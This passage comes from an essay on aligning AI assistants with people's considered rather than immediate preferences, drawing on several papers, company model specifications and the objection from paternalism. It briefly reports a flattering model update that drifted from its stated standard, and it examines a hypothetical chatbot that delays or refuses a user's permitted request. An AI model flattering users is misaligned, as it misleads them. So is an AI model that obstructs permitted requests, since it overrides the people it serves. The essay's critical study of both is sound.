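Reflection and hindsight are both ways of finding a better version of someone's preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) doubt that a general-purpose assistant can be aligned to even informed preferences. When someone learns that she was mistaken about the facts, her new preference is better informed than her old one. But people also change through drift, deliberate effort or the pressure of their circumstances, and in those cases neither the old nor the new preferences are necessarily better informed. Tan and colleagues propose training assistants to meet the standards of their social role, and they think everyone affected should help negotiate those standards.

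The good assistant they describe doesn't assume that it knows what a person wants, or apply her preferences from one part of her life to another without good reason. When she faces a hard choice, it helps her understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It recognises that her values can matter more than her immediate request, and it leaves room for those values to develop. If she wants to hurt somebody out of anger, it may try to talk her out of it. This assistant would ask Joan about the dying mother, no matter how many users prefer to hear that they have been patient long enough.

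Training on considered preferences need not depart far from RLHF. Many raters already judge how well an answer meets a criterion, such as following instructions, rather than how much they would enjoy it. Tan and colleagues conclude that raters' choices are best understood as evidence about a standard that a model can learn to apply. A developer could keep the same comparisons and reward model but ask raters which answer a good adviser would give.

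Negotiating the standard matters because the people who supply feedback are not the only ones affected. Tan and colleagues imagine that most users say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories. Adding up those preferences favours such a model, while a negotiated rule might let copyright holders veto it. Joan's friend is in a similar position. The advice affects her as much as Joan, but she never sees the two answers and can't choose between them.

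Most research has taken preferences as its target. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79 per cent neither defined nor described values, 82 per cent used preferences in place of values, and 91 per cent did not identify whose values they meant. The heavy reliance on preferences is not surprising, because they found the papers by searching for work that cited four influential papers, most of them about learning from human preferences. They also classed 53 per cent of the papers as treating values as static, but that figure is shaky because pairs of readers agreed on this classification only 51 per cent of the time.

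AI companies have written their own standards. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* presents the Model Spec as a formal framework for how models should behave, including how they should respect users' freedom. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which summarises an earlier version, describes the aim of helping users "make their own best decisions", combining "avoiding steering users with an agenda" with critical feedback where appropriate. Anthropic's equivalent for Claude is called a constitution. In its Constitutional AI method, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, and the developer then trains it on the rewrites. According to Smart and colleagues, nobody has independently evaluated Anthropic's approach, although the European Parliament chose the company's models because Anthropic claimed that the method aligns them with values.

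A written standard stops the model from earning reward just by pleasing the user, if the standard actually determines the reward. OpenAI had already published a Model Spec when it released the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, but training on thumbs-up ratings evidently made the model depart from it. People or AI judges also have to interpret the standard, and criteria that emphasise harmless-sounding values such as supportiveness can slightly increase unwarranted agreement.

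Standards can also entrench views. A rule about which opinions are acceptable fixes its authors' views at the time of writing and applies them to every user, whereas a rule about how to advise people, such as mentioning the strongest objection once, can remain useful as opinions change. Negotiating the standards involves a larger and more varied group of authors, but they are still all people living now.

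### Forecasting how values change

A year before some of them put forward the lock-in hypothesis, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to address that problem in *ProgressGym* by studying how values have changed in the past. They collected texts from 1221 to 2022 and used them to train two language models for each of nine centuries, as stand-ins for the people of that time. They summarised each model's values as 19 numbers, based on its answers to 5,104 questions about moral dilemmas and world views.

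An AI system in training then receives new preference data from each century in turn. One task scores it on how closely its values match those of the current century, and another also gives credit for matching later centuries. A third task simulates the feedback loop between people and AI, where the historical model also learns from the AI's answers. The AI can therefore hold the historical model back or move it forward, and the AI's score depends on how close the historical model comes to the values of later centuries.

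The simplest strategy is to retrain the AI on each century's preferences as they arrive. The alternative is to extrapolate from past preferences and train the AI on the result. Suppose one century's model scores an answer −1 (rejected) and the next century's model scores it +1 (preferred). Linear extrapolation gives +3 for the following century, so the AI trains on a stronger preference than any yet recorded.

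Extrapolation did not clearly outperform keeping up with current preferences. On the task that rewards anticipating later values, the more elaborate version of extrapolation scored 29.5 with standard RLHF, compared with 23.3 for keeping up. With DPO, keeping up scored higher, at 31.7 to 30.1. On the feedback-loop task, extrapolation was slightly ahead with DPO, at 39.0 to 36.7, but with RLHF it damaged the model so badly that it could no longer follow instructions. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory and far from conclusive. They also report that the historical models reflect real trends in values only to a limited extent. Nearly all the texts are in English.

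Frequent retraining prevents an old training target from outlasting the views it came from, and a successful forecast would also keep the AI from reinforcing whatever people currently think. But forecasting needs a way to tell progress from change. Although Qiu and colleagues say they make no assumption about the direction of moral progress, they score resemblance to later centuries as progress. If people had moved towards a crueller view and stayed there, an AI that adopted it early would have scored well. Extrapolation is even less suited to individuals. If Joan was annoyed with her friend on Monday and furious by Wednesday, extrapolating in a straight line would predict that by the weekend she will want to end the friendship more than ever.

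### The objection from paternalism

A system that aims at what users would endorse on reflection may in practice impose what its developer thinks they should endorse. Suppose Joan asks a chatbot for a message ending a friendship, and it delays because its developer believes she will change her mind. If she complains, the developer can always reply that she hasn't reflected enough. Tan and colleagues warn of "a tyranny of creator values" when they discuss a single powerful AI built to satisfy all of humanity's preferences. An ordinary chatbot has far less power, but it may advise hundreds of millions of people.

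Training on immediate preferences isn't neutral either, since the developer chooses the raters, writes their instructions and decides how strongly to optimise. But it does let users check whether a chatbot did what they asked. The alternatives lack this check because nobody can see whether a chatbot served a preference the user never formed. This is a good reason to keep collecting immediate feedback, perhaps as a warning that a model has become preachy or obstructive, even if it is no longer the training target.

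The objection is stronger against some remedies than others. If Joan takes part in a dialogue and then judges the answers herself, the developer uses a verdict she actually gave. Applying other people's reflective verdicts to her is more presumptuous, and applying a forecast of the next century's morality is more presumptuous still. The objection is also stronger if the chatbot refuses to write the message than if it mentions her friend's mother and then writes it, which leaves the decision with Joan.

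Defenders can appeal to consent. Joan could switch on a setting that tells the chatbot to challenge her when she is angry, much as Alice asked her assistant to refuse unhealthy food, so the standard would be her own. But most people may never open the settings, and the developer would still decide for them by choosing the default. Anyone who does open them is also expressing a preference at one moment, with little idea of what months of being challenged will be like. If Joan can switch the setting off instantly, she will probably do so on the night of the quarrel, when she needs it most, but if she can't, the developer is holding her to a past decision. Delaying the change by a day would be a reasonable compromise for advice about a friendship, but a poor one for someone who needs urgent help.

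Another reply is that a chatbot can offer arguments without steering, as OpenAI intends its models to do. Joan would hear what she had missed and decide for herself. This is the most attractive answer to the charge of paternalism, because it respects her judgement and gives her more to consider. However, a chatbot can influence people a great deal even when it isn't meant to. In the experiments on conspiracy theories, a model told to inform and not persuade lowered belief about as much as one that argued openly. On questions without a factual answer, somebody still has to choose which considerations to mention and which to put first.

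Formal methods for reasoning about arguments may help a little with the choice of considerations. Tan and colleagues describe systems that record which arguments attack which others and work out which can be accepted together. Applied to kidney sales, such a system would keep both positions that Samir could have reached. A developer could train a model on both, and Tan and colleagues suggest that keeping several defensible positions may be important for avoiding dogmatism. The developer could also randomly vary which argument users see first. That would prevent the chatbot from pushing a whole population in one direction, but it could still sway individual users.

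Users could also choose between assistants with different standards, which fits Tan and colleagues' hope for many AI systems that serve different ends. Choice limits any one developer's power, but it also lets immediate preferences influence which product people pick. When people tried unlabelled agreeing, neutral and challenging chatbots, slightly more than half wanted to continue with the agreeing one. If people choose the same way when they buy, companies that sell challenging assistants will lose customers to those that sell agreeable ones. People might choose differently if they were asked at a calm moment, after trying each kind for a few weeks, but companies have little reason to make their customers wait.

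None of these replies provides a neutral way to find out what people would prefer on reflection. The suggestions in a dialogue, a video of a car crashing and the choice of which consequences to show can all affect the answer. A developer can measure how much they matter by randomly assigning people to different methods and comparing the results, both immediately and some months later. If several fair methods lead to much the same preference, that is reasonable evidence that people hold it and that no single method created it. If the methods disagree, there may be no considered preference to train on. The developer could then raise the penalty weight $\beta$ for such questions, so that a slim majority under one method doesn't become nearly uniform behaviour. The model would stay close to its starting mix of answers. That mix has its own leanings, but the developer would not be presenting them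 as what people want on reflection.
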